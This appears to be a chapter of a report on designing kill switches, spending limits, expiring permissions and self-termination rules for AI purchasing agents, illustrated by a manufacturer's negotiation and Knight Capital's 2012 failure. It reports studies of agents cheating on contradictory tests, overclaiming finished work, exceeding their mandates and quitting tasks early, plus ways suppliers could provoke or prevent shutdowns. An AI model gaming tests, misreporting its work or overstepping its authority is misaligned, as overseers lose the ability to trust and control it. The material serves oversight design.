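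Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, built a simple version of such a control. The test agent runs in a loop that never ends by itself. Before each action, ordinary code checks an external setting that the agent cannot change, and halts the loop if someone has switched the setting to "stop". If nobody does, the loop stops after 50 steps.

Small details can make even this design fail. In Hemingway's first example, the agent keeps running if the setting is missing, although the article recommends the opposite for real systems. The example also stores the setting in an environment variable, which people can't normally change from outside once a program has started, so a firm that copied the example unchanged could press its switch without stopping the agent. Hemingway notes that a real system would use a shared database or a similar service instead.

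The natural place for a negotiating agent's kill switch is the software that checks offers before suppliers see them. Every offer and acceptance already passes through this software, so a single setting there blocks them all, whatever the agent is doing.

### The stop sequence

The operator should write the sequence down in advance and automate as much of it as possible, particularly the first two steps:

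1. Block new commitments. The checking software refuses every offer and acceptance, including any still waiting in a queue.
2. Revoke payment and messaging rights. For the manufacturer, these are the agent's login to the purchasing system, its right to send email and any payment card it can use.
3. Withdraw open offers. A person or a separate program does this from another account, since the agent's account no longer works.
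4. Notify the counterparties. Each supplier learns that the agent has stopped and whom to contact instead.
5. Preserve the log. The operator saves the agent's memory, copies the log and sends its latest hash to someone outside the firm.
6. Hand over to a named person, who confirms taking charge of the open offers and finished deals.

Blocking comes first because it happens in one place and takes effect immediately, whereas revocation can involve several systems and take minutes. If the block fails, the operator should disconnect the agent from the network or end the process at once, even if some records are lost. Otherwise it is better to save the memory before ending the process, because when a program shuts down, it loses whatever it has not written to disk.

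The agent's mailbox must continue to receive messages. An operator who closes it completely will not see an acceptance that arrives a minute later.

The buyer now reads the messages to C. At 13:58 the agent wrote, "If you can deliver by the 20th, we'll take 1,000 at $46." It put this in free text instead of the offer form, so the ledger didn't include it. If C agrees, the manufacturer may owe $94,000 for 2,000 units. The buyer withdraws the proposal at 14:01.

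The buyer must also decide whether to reject B's offer. Rejecting it would prevent a forgotten copy of the agent from accepting it, but leaving it open would give the manufacturer a fallback if A ran into trouble that afternoon. The buyer leaves it open because the risk is small once the credentials are gone.

The notice to suppliers can simply say that the agent stopped acting for the manufacturer at 14:00, that later messages from its address are invalid, and that questions should go to the buyer. Without the notice, a supplier may still be able to rely on the agent's authority. The notice to A should add that its order stands, or A might stop work on it. The suppliers don't need to know why the agent was stopped.

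### Messages that cross

C's reply, "Yes, the 20th works", reaches the buyer at 14:02. C sent it at 14:00:50, ten seconds before the buyer sent the withdrawal. The manufacturer's log shows the buyer withdrawing before any acceptance arrived, and C's log shows C accepting before any withdrawal arrived. Both logs are accurate, and whether a contract exists depends on the law on withdrawing offers.

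A faster switch would make such crossings rarer but could not prevent them, because no switch controls a message that has already been sent. After a stop, the operator should therefore treat every open offer as live until the counterparty confirms otherwise, and keep the money for it in reserve. In this case the buyer enters C's $46,000 in the ledger by hand and phones C, which agrees in writing that there is no order.

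The stop command can get lost too. If the buyer presses the switch and the screen shows no response, the command may never have arrived, or it may have worked and the confirmation got lost. The buyer can't tell which, so it makes sense to press again, and a second press must therefore do no harm.

Pressing a kill switch twice should have the same effect as pressing it once, a property engineers call idempotence. If the switch works like the play button on a music player, the second press restarts the agent. If the command is "cancel the latest order", the first press might cancel the proposal to C and the second might send A a cancellation. The command should instead name the desired result, "no new commitments from this agent", and each withdrawal should carry the number of the offer it withdraws.

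Commands can also arrive late or in the wrong order. If somebody stops the agent, resumes it and then stops it again, a delayed "resume" could arrive last and undo the second stop. Each resume command should therefore identify the stop it ends, and the software should ignore it if a newer stop is in force.

### What six minutes cost

The manufacturer's agent makes one large purchase, but other agents make many small ones. Suppose an agent that buys workshop supplies develops a fault and makes 20 commitments a minute at $500 each. Someone takes two minutes to notice, three to decide whether to stop it and one to find the kill switch.

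20 commitments a minute × $500 × 6 minutes = $60,000

The firm may return or use some of the goods, so the loss could be smaller than the commitments. Only one of the six minutes involved the switch itself. A better button might save 30 seconds, or $5,000 in commitments. A rule that lets the person on duty stop the agent without consulting anyone might save most of the three minutes spent deciding, or up to $30,000.

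An automatic limit stops the agent without waiting for a person. If software blocks the agent once it has committed $5,000 within ten minutes, the faulty agent reaches the limit after ten purchases, or 30 seconds. The limit works at night, at weekends and when nobody has noticed a problem. Hemingway retells a second-hand story of four research agents, two of which passed messages back and forth for 11 days while every health check looked normal. The owners found out from a $47,000 bill, so they would have had no reason to press a kill switch before then.

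Automatic limits catch only what someone thought to measure. Umoh's example is an agent that books a nonrefundable flight for the wrong date but stays within its budget. A tight limit also blocks legitimate purchases on a busy day, and operators who tire of that will raise it, perhaps until it no longer protects them. A firm needs automatic limits to cap the damage from fast faults and a manual switch for faults that no limit covers.

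### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Trading firms have the longest experience with both kinds of control. The best-known failure happened at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described the events in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

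In July 2012 Knight was installing new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one. That server still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the code. When trading opened on August 1, 2012, the server began sending orders to the market for customers and kept sending them after the customers' orders were filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the server.

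The manufacturer's agent had a similar but far slower fault at 13:55. Knight's 212 customer orders turned into millions of orders and more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and $3.15 billion of short positions (shares it had sold without owning). It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

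Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed those emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Soon after the opening, senior employees saw on a monitoring screen that large positions were building up. The screen did not display the limits, raised no automatic alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technology team looked for the cause while the servers kept trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly. Those servers then began to run the old code as well, which made the problem worse. A team that disconnects first can investigate without adding to the loss, even if its first guess about the cause is wrong.

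The unwanted positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working automatic limit would have blocked further orders almost at once. Knight had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies in one of its trading groups, but its position limits for some other groups left out the exposure from outstanding orders. This is the same mistake as letting the manufacturer's agent send three $50,000 offers on one budget.

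### Rules for trading firms

The SEC had already adopted a rule against this, the market access rule, in November 2010. It requires brokers that connect directly to an exchange to have controls designed to prevent orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). The limits must cover each customer's total and the firm's own, so splitting a large purchase into small orders does not avoid them. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) requires the broker, with limited exceptions, to keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". Knight's chief executive had signed the annual certificate for the rule five months before the failure.

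FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists recent failings by firms, including setting unreasonable limits and relying on outside vendors' tools that they don't understand. Buyers of negotiation software can easily make the second mistake. A client of a company such as Pactum should find out which limits the vendor's software enforces and test them before relying on them.

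In the European Union, *Article 12 Kill functionality* of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires an investment firm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, trading desk or client behind each order. Without that information, it could not stop one faulty program and leave the rest running.

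In a 2017 answer titled *Kill functionality*, ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, explained that firms may meet the regulation with a combination of switches and written procedures, and may proceed gradually to avoid disrupting the market. But one decision by the firm must be enough to withdraw all or some of its orders. This is a good standard for a purchasing agent that two companies operate jointly. The client should be able to stop the agent with one call or click, without first having to persuade the vendor's support desk.

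A kill switch can't undo a deal once the other side has accepted. On an exchange, it cancels orders that nobody has matched yet but doesn't reverse trades, which is why Knight was left with its positions. The manufacturer's contract with A is like a completed trade, so stopping the agent would not cancel it.

Exchanges also provide help that a private buyer doesn't have. The related *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, as copied in the handbook of the FCA, the UK financial regulator, requires a trading venue to have its own kill switch. The venue can use it to cancel a member's orders if the member asks and is technically unable to cancel them itself. The venue can also cancel completed transactions when its own systems malfunction. The manufacturer and suppliers A, B and C have no venue between them, so if the manufacturer's systems fail at 14:00, someone has to telephone all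 three suppliers. A seller on Xianyu is better placed, because Alibaba could block the agent's offers there.

Orders on an exchange also have a fixed format and a number, so software can list them all instantly. A person may need several minutes to find an offer in a chat message, as happened with the proposal to C.

### How card networks stop an agent's payments

Payments by agents have moved beyond trials. In July 2026, Visa announced live purchases by agents on participating merchants' websites in Europe (Visa, 2026). Banks and card networks can stop these payments in several ways.

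The bluntest way to stop an agent is to refuse its payment. JPMorgan Chase blocks agents that shop with a card number the customer has given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report. Agents already use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. The payments company Stripe gets agents' purchases through with single-use virtual cards, which a misbehaving agent can't use for a second purchase. Merchants complain that these cards count as commercial ones and cost more to accept.

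A more precise method uses tokens, which are substitute card numbers that a bank can cancel without cancelling the card. Visa describes tokens tied to a single agent, with controls meant to keep the agent's payments in line with the user's instructions. In principle, a customer could have a faulty agent's token cancelled and keep using the card. Agents must also register so that Visa can check their signatures when they retrieve payment credentials.

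Mastercard's *Token Life Cycle Management* describes how a bank can suspend a token and later resume it, or delete it permanently. Its examples concern lost phones, but an agent presents much the same problem because the bank has to act without the device's help. One deletion setting removes the token only from the customer's device and leaves it active on Mastercard's platform. Using that setting on a rogue agent would be close to ending its process while leaving its credentials valid.

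Copies also complicate kill switches. Under SoFi Tech Solutions' *Token Lifecycle Management*, clients suspend or delete a card's Mastercard tokens one at a time, so anyone who has given several agents access to a card would have to find and stop each token.

Other ways to stop an agent depend on the agent itself. Bank of America's developer documentation describes how an agent can cancel a purchase when the customer decides against it. This is convenient, but it would not have helped Yue.

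For very fast payments, a spending limit matters more than a kill switch. In June, Mastercard launched a service for payments between machines, some worth only fractions of a cent, with spending limits that software enforces (Mastercard, 2026). In the example in *Agent Pay for Machines*, a coffee shop approves a plan and a spending limit for building its website. The agent then pays service providers with digital vouchers, which they later bundle and submit for payment. Mastercard guarantees settlement, which reassures the providers but presumably also means that the shop must still pay for any voucher handed over before the agent was stopped.

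A merchant holding a signed authorisation, such as an AP2 mandate, needs a way to learn that the user has withdrawn it. Schrock (2026), in *Portable Revocation Statements for Action-Bound Authorization Artifacts*, argues that engineers are defining such authorisations faster than the means to retract them, and proposes a signed notice of withdrawal that anyone can verify offline. The proposal is one company's draft, and a merchant that has not received the notice would still see a valid mandate. Short expiry times are a simpler protection because they limit how long a withdrawn authorisation can still be used.

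Stopping a payment does not cancel the purchase. If the manufacturer's bank blocks the agent's card at 14:00, seller A can still send an invoice for $48,000.

### False alarms, misuse and drills

A kill switch is of little use if people are afraid to use it. Buyers may hesitate if stopping the agent could make the firm miss a good deal and they expect to be blamed for a false alarm. Stopping early is usually the better choice. Suppose a needless pause of the workshop agent costs $500 in staff time and missed bargains, while a real fault loses $5,000 a minute after returns. Pausing one minute sooner is then worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above 10%.

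Pausing the agent is riskier near a deadline. If A had not yet accepted and the buyer paused the agent at 16:45 on Friday because of a false alarm, the factory might end up without parts. The buyer needs suppliers' contact details and the latest offers within reach to finish the purchase by hand.

People can also misuse the switch. An employee who favours C could stop the agent just as B is about to win the order. A supplier could send odd messages to trigger an automatic stop, then offer the buyer a poor price ten minutes before the deadline. An attacker who gained access to the switch could halt all of a firm's purchasing. The log should therefore record who stopped the agent, when and why, and someone else should review it.

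Requiring two people to approve every stop would prevent some of this, but the delay would be expensive when an agent makes 20 commitments a minute. It makes more sense to let any one of several named people pause the agent and to require a second person's approval before it resumes. Stops that affect many negotiations need a little more care. CQG's *Emergency Controls*, a page that the trading-software company built in response to the EU rule, lets users cancel orders by customer, account, trader or algorithm, and asks them to confirm the request. Confirming takes a few seconds and may keep a firm from stopping 200 negotiations that are working properly along with the faulty one.

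Firms also need to practise stopping an agent, because a stop can fail in ways that nobody notices when reading the plan. In a drill, the manufacturer could have its agent bargain with an invented supplier and measure the time between the alert and the agent's last message. The buyer should press the switch twice. Someone should then try to send an offer with the revoked login, restart the program, and deliver a late acceptance from the invented supplier to see who picks it up.

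The drill needs limits because test data can leak into live trading. In October 2011, ten months before its collapse, Knight ran a weekend disaster-recovery test with artificial data. On Monday morning one of its desks was still using that data to quote real prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC faulted Knight for then fixing only that error and not considering what else could send bad orders.

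The manufacturer should also run a drill in which nobody answers the alert. The buyer may well be at lunch at 13:55 on a Friday, and then the agent stops only if a preset rule stops it.

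## Self-termination: agents that end their own operation

If the buyer is at lunch at 13:55 and nobody presses the kill switch, the agent keeps bargaining with C, and the manufacturer may end up with a duplicate order. A rule that ended the agent when A accepted at 11:31 would prevent this without anyone watching.

In self-termination, the "agent" that ends itself is the whole program, including the ordinary software around the language model, and that software is usually the better place for the rule. Three other events look similar:

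| Event | What decides it | Can the agent still accept B's offer? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent walks away from C | The agent's bargaining strategy | Yes |
| The program crashes | Nothing, it is an accident | Yes, if it restarts |
| The buyer presses the kill switch | A human | No, if the switch works |
| The agent terminates itself | A preset rule | No, if the rule also covers restarts and copies |

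Walking away from a negotiation is a bargaining skill, which Zhang and colleagues tested using cases in which no price suited both sides. Any agreement therefore counted as a failure. An agent that passes such a test can leave one counterparty when no deal is possible, but it keeps operating and bargaining with others.

Self-termination can look like a crash from the outside, so an agent that shuts itself down under a rule should record that it did so. Otherwise, the software that restarts failed programs may treat the shutdown as a fault and start the agent again.

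### Four triggers

The most natural trigger for self-termination is completing the task. At 11:31 the manufacturer's ledger shows that the agent has bought 1,000 units out of 1,000, and a simple comparison of the two numbers can shut the agent down. Knight Capital's old code had a rule like this until the firm moved its counter. Some tasks have no such number. An agent told to "keep looking for better suppliers" will never finish, so it needs another trigger.

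Another trigger is a limit on time or budget. The manufacturer's agent must stop at 17:00, and it might also be limited to 30 rounds per supplier or $20 of model use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a hard cap on steps, typically 20 to 50, and a check for lack of progress. That check could end the talks with A after both sides repeat the same price three times.

Such limits matter most when the task is impossible. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, treats each attempt at a task as another chance for the agent to exceed its authority. Suppose no supplier will sell for $50 or less. On each attempt, the agent has a chance e of making a commitment outside its mandate and a chance g of giving up safely. If those chances stay constant, the chance of an unauthorised commitment within K attempts is

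e/(e + g) × [1 − (1 − e − g)ᴷ].

If on each attempt an agent has a 1% chance of exceeding its mandate and a 4% chance of giving up, its overall chance of exceeding the mandate is about 8% after ten attempts and approaches 20% with no limit on attempts. An agent with the same 1% chance that never gives up reaches 63% after 100 attempts and will almost certainly exceed its mandate eventually. The chances per attempt may not stay constant in practice, since an agent that knows it has two attempts left may take more risks.

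It also helps to tell the agent that it may stop. Bouke describes a benchmark of coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Giving agents an option to abort reduced cheating from 54% to 9%.

Lost contact with the operator is a separate trigger for self-termination, because nobody can stop an agent they can't reach. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* doesn't include lost contact among its exit conditions.

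The remaining trigger is a fault that the agent detects in itself. Its ledger might show an order for 1,000 units while A's confirmation shows 10,000, or the agent might restart and find part of its memory missing. This trigger is the least reliable of the four, because the fault may also affect the agent's ability to detect it.

### Expiring permission

An agent with expiring permission may act only while the operator keeps renewing its authority. The operator's system sends a signed renewal, often called a stay-alive signal, every 60 seconds. If three renewals in a row fail to arrive, the software that checks the agent's offers blocks all further offers and acceptances, then terminates the agent.

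If the connection fails just after a renewal arrives, the agent misses renewals 60, 120 and 180 seconds later. It can therefore act unsupervised for at most three minutes, plus any time the software allows for late messages. The faulty workshop agent could still spend $30,000 in that time, so the firm also needs the spending limit.

A shorter bound causes more false stops. If each renewal has an independent 1% chance of getting lost, the chance of losing any given three in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. The agent should receive 1,440 renewals a day, so it would stop by mistake about once every 700 days of continuous running. The table shows the effect of allowing more or fewer misses.

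| Misses before the agent stops | Longest unsupervised action | Average time between false stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 2 | 2 minutes | 1 week |
| 3 | 3 minutes | Almost 2 years |
| 4 | 4 minutes | About 190 years |

The 190-year figure is doubtful, since no office network runs that long without a four-minute outage. Real losses cluster because they share a cause, such as a broken router, an expired security certificate or a restart of the server that sends the renewals. If the manufacturer's network fails for five minutes once a month, the agent will stop by mistake about once a month, about 23 times as often as the calculation suggests. Allowing six misses would prevent these stops, though allowing four would not, but the agent could then act unsupervised for six minutes.

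A shared outage also stops every agent at once. A firm with 200 negotiations in progress would have to take over all of them by hand, perhaps while its own network is down. Recovery would be easier if the agents paused first and ended their operation only if the outage lasted more than a few minutes.

If a renewal sent at 14:01 gets stuck in a queue and arrives at 14:20, it could restart an agent that has already stopped. Each renewal should therefore include its expiry time.

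The firm also has to decide what a renewal should show. If a script sends one every minute whatever happens, the renewals show only that a computer and a network are working. The two research agents that exchanged messages for 11 days would have kept receiving such renewals. Before sending each one, the script should check that the log is still receiving entries, that the ledger balances and that a named person is on duty. Nobody can check all this by hand every minute, but a buyer could renew the agent's authority each morning.

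### Orphans, cells and exchanges

Researchers faced the same problem in the 1990s with mobile agents, programs that moved from computer to computer on a user's behalf, for instance to find the cheapest flower shop. A user who no longer needed such an agent might not know where it was. *A Protocol for Orphan Detection and Termination in Mobile Agent Systems* (Baumann, 1997) defined an orphan as an agent no longer needed by the application that used it. Orphans were hard to recognise. For example, one agent could create another, tell it to report to a third that did not exist yet, and then end. The second agent still had a purpose, but the computer hosting it had no way to detect that.

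Baumann's "energy" method gave each agent a limited allowance of energy, which it used for computing time and other services. When the allowance ran low, the agent could ask its creator for more and sleep while it waited. When the allowance reached zero, the host computer removed the agent. Any agent it created had to take its energy from the parent's allowance. Otherwise, a program could run forever by copying itself just before it expired.

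The method had drawbacks. An application that checked its agents only every other week would have to wake up more often just to send them energy, or give them so much that the limit had little effect. The user also could not stop a particular agent immediately, and could only stop sending it energy and wait for the rest to run out.

*The Shadow Approach* (Baumann and Rothermel, 1998) replaced the energy with a small record, the shadow, kept on a computer with a permanent network connection. At regular intervals, each agent's host checked whether the agent's shadow still existed. The user could end a whole group of agents by deleting one shadow, without knowing where any of them were. If the host couldn't reach the shadow after several tries, it treated the shadow as deleted and removed the agent. An unwanted agent could therefore survive for at most the checking interval plus the time allowed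 for those tries. A new agent received only its parent's remaining time. The same rule should apply if the manufacturer's agent starts a helper to bargain with C.

Sterritt and Hinchey (2018), in *Apoptotic Computing*, call this kind of design "programmed death by default". Apoptotic computing is named after apoptosis, the process by which a cell destroys itself unless it keeps receiving signals to stay alive. In the strong version, a program likewise ends when its stay-alive signals stop, even if they stop because communication has failed. In the weak version, the program ends only when it receives a self-destruct signal, so it keeps running if that signal is lost.

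An old task can be unsafe to run even when the agent's credentials are still valid. When operators gave a new computer the name of one retired years earlier, it received email up to three years old that had been waiting on other machines. A purchasing agent that resumed after three years could do more damage, because it might still have a valid login and a list of parts to buy. Under death by default, its authority would have lapsed years before.

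Ending the program may be too drastic. A NASA method described by Tech Briefs also allows a system to sleep or go on standby when something seems wrong. For the manufacturer's agent, standby would be suitable during a brief network failure, and termination would be suitable once a deadline has passed.

Exchanges use cancel-on-disconnect, which cancels a member's orders rather than stopping its program. According to Cboe's *Automatic Cancel on Disconnect or Malfunction*, the exchange cancels a member's open orders if it receives no message from the member for two heartbeat intervals. The shortest interval is five seconds, so the exchange can cancel orders after ten seconds of silence. Cboe advises members to base the interval on the delay and reliability of their connection.

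Cancel-on-disconnect protection often has gaps. CME Group's *Cancel on Disconnect* exempts orders that are good until cancelled or until a stated date. TMX's *Cancel on Disconnect*, for the Canadian markets, has similar exceptions but also blocks new orders from the disconnected session. At the cryptocurrency exchange Deribit, customers must ask for the protection, and according to Deribit's *Cancel On Disconnect*, any order they leave out stays open. Borsa Istanbul's *COD (Cancel on Disconnect)* suspends orders instead of cancelling them, so a trader can reactivate them after a false alarm.

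An exchange can cancel an order because it holds the order. The manufacturer's offers are in the suppliers' inboxes, and the suppliers won't cancel them just because the manufacturer's network stops responding. This is another reason to give each offer an expiry date.

### Language models that stop too early or too late

Researchers have found both kinds of mistake in language-model agents. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) classified the failures in 1,642 runs by teams of agents. Of these failures, 12.4% were not recognising when to stop, 6.2% were stopping too early, and 15.7% were repeating a step needlessly. These are shares of failures, not runs, so they don't show how often a firm's own agent will stop at the wrong time.

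The same model can be prone to stopping too early and to stopping too late. Hugging Face's *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* reports on 310 runs of IT tasks in which one model, Kimi-K2, was especially prone to both errors. Setting it to run longer would reduce the first error and probably worsen the second.

Some agents have no reliable way to stop. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 potentially endless loops in 47 of them. In one assistant, whenever the model returned an empty answer, the program added the instruction "Respond with a real output" and tried again, with no limit on the number of tries. The 47 projects are 0.7% of the total, but the scan could find only faults visible in the code, so it would miss two agents that repeat the same offers forever.

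All 68 loops lacked a firm limit. Many had an exit that depended on the model's output or a tool's result, so they might never end. Even with a limit of 30 rounds per negotiation, the manufacturer's agent can bargain indefinitely if its software opens a new negotiation whenever one fails. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) tries several measures of whether further work is improving an answer, but only its final, unconditional limit guarantees that the loop stops.

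An agent may also finish its task without detecting that it has. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on simulated household tasks, such as turning on a lamp. The models had to work out from camera images whether they had succeeded, then end with a report. Two models each achieved the goal in about 40% of episodes, but the first both achieved it and ended with a correct report in 37.1% of episodes, and the second in only 17.4%. The second model often reached the goal but carried on until it ran out of steps. The manufacturer's agent makes the same error when it keeps talking to C after A has filled the order. Its error should be easier to correct, because the ledger already records that the order is filled.

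A bargaining agent can lose value by stopping late, even when the deal is good. The models that Liang and Xu tested reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations but took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for a theoretically ideal negotiator. They captured 95.4% of the available value before accounting for delay and 66.2% after. The result depends on how much value is lost with each round of delay, and a manufacturer with parts in stock until next month may lose almost nothing.

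Agents can also stop before they finish a task. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a model that was assigned a research project. Within 65 seconds it wrote a hypothesis, announced that it was stopping and waited for its next instruction, having run no experiments. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) found that running out of time caused most failures on long computer tasks, but in 14 runs the agent had done most of the work and quit with plenty of time left. A purchasing agent would make the same mistake if it agreed a price and ended the negotiation without setting a delivery date.

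Using several agents instead of one may replace stopping too early with getting stuck. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) found that single agents more often stopped early on tasks with loosely connected steps, while teams more often got stuck on tasks where each step depended on the last. If the manufacturer gave each supplier its own agent, A's agent might reserve the money and wait for the quantity while B's agent reserved the quantity and waited for the money, so neither could proceed. A time limit on reservations would free them.

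Timing matters as much as the decision to stop. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should have carried out one task and held back from the other, for example because a tool had failed or the instructions conflicted. The best model got both right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 of the 17 scored below 50%. Some agents cancelled a flight before discovering that they couldn't book the replacement. Stronger models have appeared since, but in the study, skill at completing tasks was a poor predictor of skill at holding back, so a firm should test the two separately.

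Bouke reviewed 102 safety evaluations of agents and found that only 26 treated safe stopping as a separate outcome. In 13 of 22 reported incidents where agents exceeded their permitted scope or tried to, the agents continued when they should have stopped. These incidents are a selected group, so they show that the problem occurs outside benchmarks but not how common it is.

### What is still open at 17:00

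Suppose the buyer has cleared up the talks with C, and the agent is due to expire at 17:00. B's offer of 1,000 units at $47 remains open until 18:00. The offer creates no exposure, but if A calls at 17:20 to cancel its order, the buyer can fall back on B's offer only if a person knows about it.

Offers the agent has made are more dangerous. For example, in a week when A has not accepted, the agent makes B an offer at 16:40 of $47 a unit, open until 18:00. The agent shuts itself down at 17:00. At 17:30 the buyer sees no completed order and buys the parts from the catalogue for $50,000. At 17:45 B accepts the offer, which is still open, and the manufacturer owes $97,000 for the two orders.

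No offer should therefore stay open after the agent shuts down unless someone takes it over. The checking software can enforce this for outgoing offers by blocking any that expires after the shutdown, unless a named person has agreed to handle it. The agent can't choose the expiry time of B's offer, so it has to pass the offer to the buyer or decline it before 17:00.

An offer that expires at 17:00 still expires too late, because B's acceptance could leave at 16:59:50 and arrive after the agent has ended. The manufacturer might stop new offers at 16:30 and make all earlier ones expire by 16:45. That leaves 15 minutes to record late replies, tell suppliers whom to contact, and have the buyer confirm receipt of the handover. If the buyer doesn't reply, the software should ask a second person. If nobody takes over, it should withdraw whatever it can and decline B's offer.

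An unplanned ending gives no such warning. If the agent loses contact with the operator at 14:05, an offer valid until 16:45 will stay open for more than two and a half hours after the agent stops. Shorter offers reduce this gap. If offers last 15 minutes and the agent's permission lapses three minutes after contact is lost, a supplier can accept at most 18 minutes after the loss. The software can issue a new offer every 15 minutes while the agent has permission, although suppliers may dislike having so little time to decide.

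### When the agent must judge its own fault

An agent that missed A's acceptance will treat the order as still open, so a rule that depends on the agent's judgement will not stop it.

*CodeActionBench* (2026) supports this worry. Its agents wrote programs to control a robot and had to state at the end whether they had succeeded. Across three set-ups with 75 attempts each, they correctly reported 88% to 98% of their successes but only 29% to 70% of their failures. Some of the remaining failures ended without a clear statement, so not all of them were false claims of success.

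Similar errors occur in office work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the false claims it collected overstated what the agent had achieved. In one case, a coding agent passed 225 tests, sent its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done". *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that training may reward reports that look successful even when the work is incomplete. Claiming to have finished a tedious task also takes less effort than finishing it.

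Most of the four triggers can work without the agent's judgement. A clock can enforce the deadline, the ledger can show whether the order is full, and ordinary software can count missed renewals. In 1997, Baumann required that the host system, not the agent, decide whether an agent was an orphan.

The agent should still be allowed to ask to stop early, but it must never be able to extend its deadline, refill its budget or cancel a stop. An early stop might cost the manufacturer $2,000 on a missed bargain, while an unwanted second order costs nearly $50,000. Because models also stop without good reason, the system should respond to a reported fault by pausing the agent and calling the buyer, and should end the agent only if nobody responds.

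### When a supplier provokes the shutdown

Preset shutdown rules are predictable, so a supplier can exploit them. If the agent shuts down after 100 rounds in total, supplier A can make dozens of one-cent concessions until the limit is reached. If it shuts down after three errors, A can send three broken messages. A might do this to force the buyer into a hurried deal or to keep a favorable offer open. Suppose A holds an offer from the agent at $48 and supplier C then offers $43. The agent would withdraw its offer to A unless A triggered a shutdown first.

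The best defence is to give each supplier its own allowance of rounds and errors, and to end only that supplier's talks when the allowance runs out. Supplier A then gains little by misbehaving, because the agent continues negotiating with B and C. The manufacturer should keep the thresholds secret and record what triggered each stop, so the buyer can see that A's messages came just before the stop.

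Renewals need a separate channel that suppliers can't reach. Otherwise an attacker could flood the manufacturer's public server with traffic, block the renewals and end every negotiation. Designers of apoptotic systems have long known about this weakness. Relying on the kill switch alone doesn't remove it, because the same flood could block an explicit stop command and leave an agent running. For a purchasing agent, an unwanted stop is usually less harmful than a failure to stop, if a person can finish the order.

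A supplier could also try to keep the agent running. Hou and colleagues warn that outsiders can craft messages that make an agent retry repeatedly at its owner's expense. A spending limit for each supplier also protects against this.

### Combining expiry with a kill switch

Expiring permission is a useful backup for the kill switch because it works even if no command reaches the agent. If the buyer presses the switch at 14:00 and the command gets lost, the buyer's system can also stop sending renewals, and the agent will lose its authority within about three minutes. Expiry also covers forgotten test copies, which an operator can't switch off because nobody knows about them. As long as every copy needs its own renewal, these copies will lose their authority because nobody is renewing them.

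The kill switch is still needed for anything that can't wait three minutes, and for faults that no rule describes, such as buying the wrong part at a fair price.

Whether a kill switch stops the agent or the agent stops itself, somebody must be available afterwards to answer suppliers' questions. If a company has nobody to take over at night, it should let the agent collect suppliers' offers overnight but make no firm offers of its own. The buyer can then use the agent's records to accept a supplier's offer in the morning.

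## Self-deletion: what an agent may erase when it ends

The buyer can use the agent's records the next morning only if the agent has not erased them. Ending a program and erasing its data are separate acts. When the manufacturer's agent shuts down at 17:00, its logins still work, and its saved notes and messages stay on the disk until someone removes them. An agent can also erase data without ending, such as by clearing its notes on supplier C while it bargains with supplier B.

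Some of this material is dangerous to keep. A login that still works after the agent ends has little legitimate use and could be stolen. If the $50 limit leaks from the log, the manufacturer could pay up to $2,000 more for its next order. Data protection law also restricts what can be kept, especially when an agent deals with private individuals. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets a firm keep personal data only as long as the purpose of processing it requires, so an agent that sold a bicycle has no obvious reason to keep the buyer's address for years.

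Some records have to outlast the agent. If 80 of supplier A's parts crack in March, the manufacturer must be able to show what A promised. An auditor may ask why the manufacturer paid $48 when supplier B offered $47. A firm that erases records it knows a court will want may also be destroying evidence, which courts punish.

### A rule for each kind of material

The operator should erase the agent's credentials first, but has to revoke each one at the system that accepts it before destroying the agent's copy. Otherwise, someone who has already stolen a password could still use it. The operator should keep the public keys and the time of revocation, in case A later questions the signature on Friday's offer.

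The agent's working memory consists of notes, summaries and half-finished plans. Most of it is worthless once the order is complete, and some of it can do harm. For example, a supplier's false rumour about B's factory can influence next month's negotiation. The next negotiation should therefore start without the old working memory. Anything that influenced an offer should already be in the log, and A's final price belongs in the purchase history, where a buyer can correct it. After a fault or an emergency stop, however, the memory may show what went wrong, so the operator should keep it until someone has investigated.

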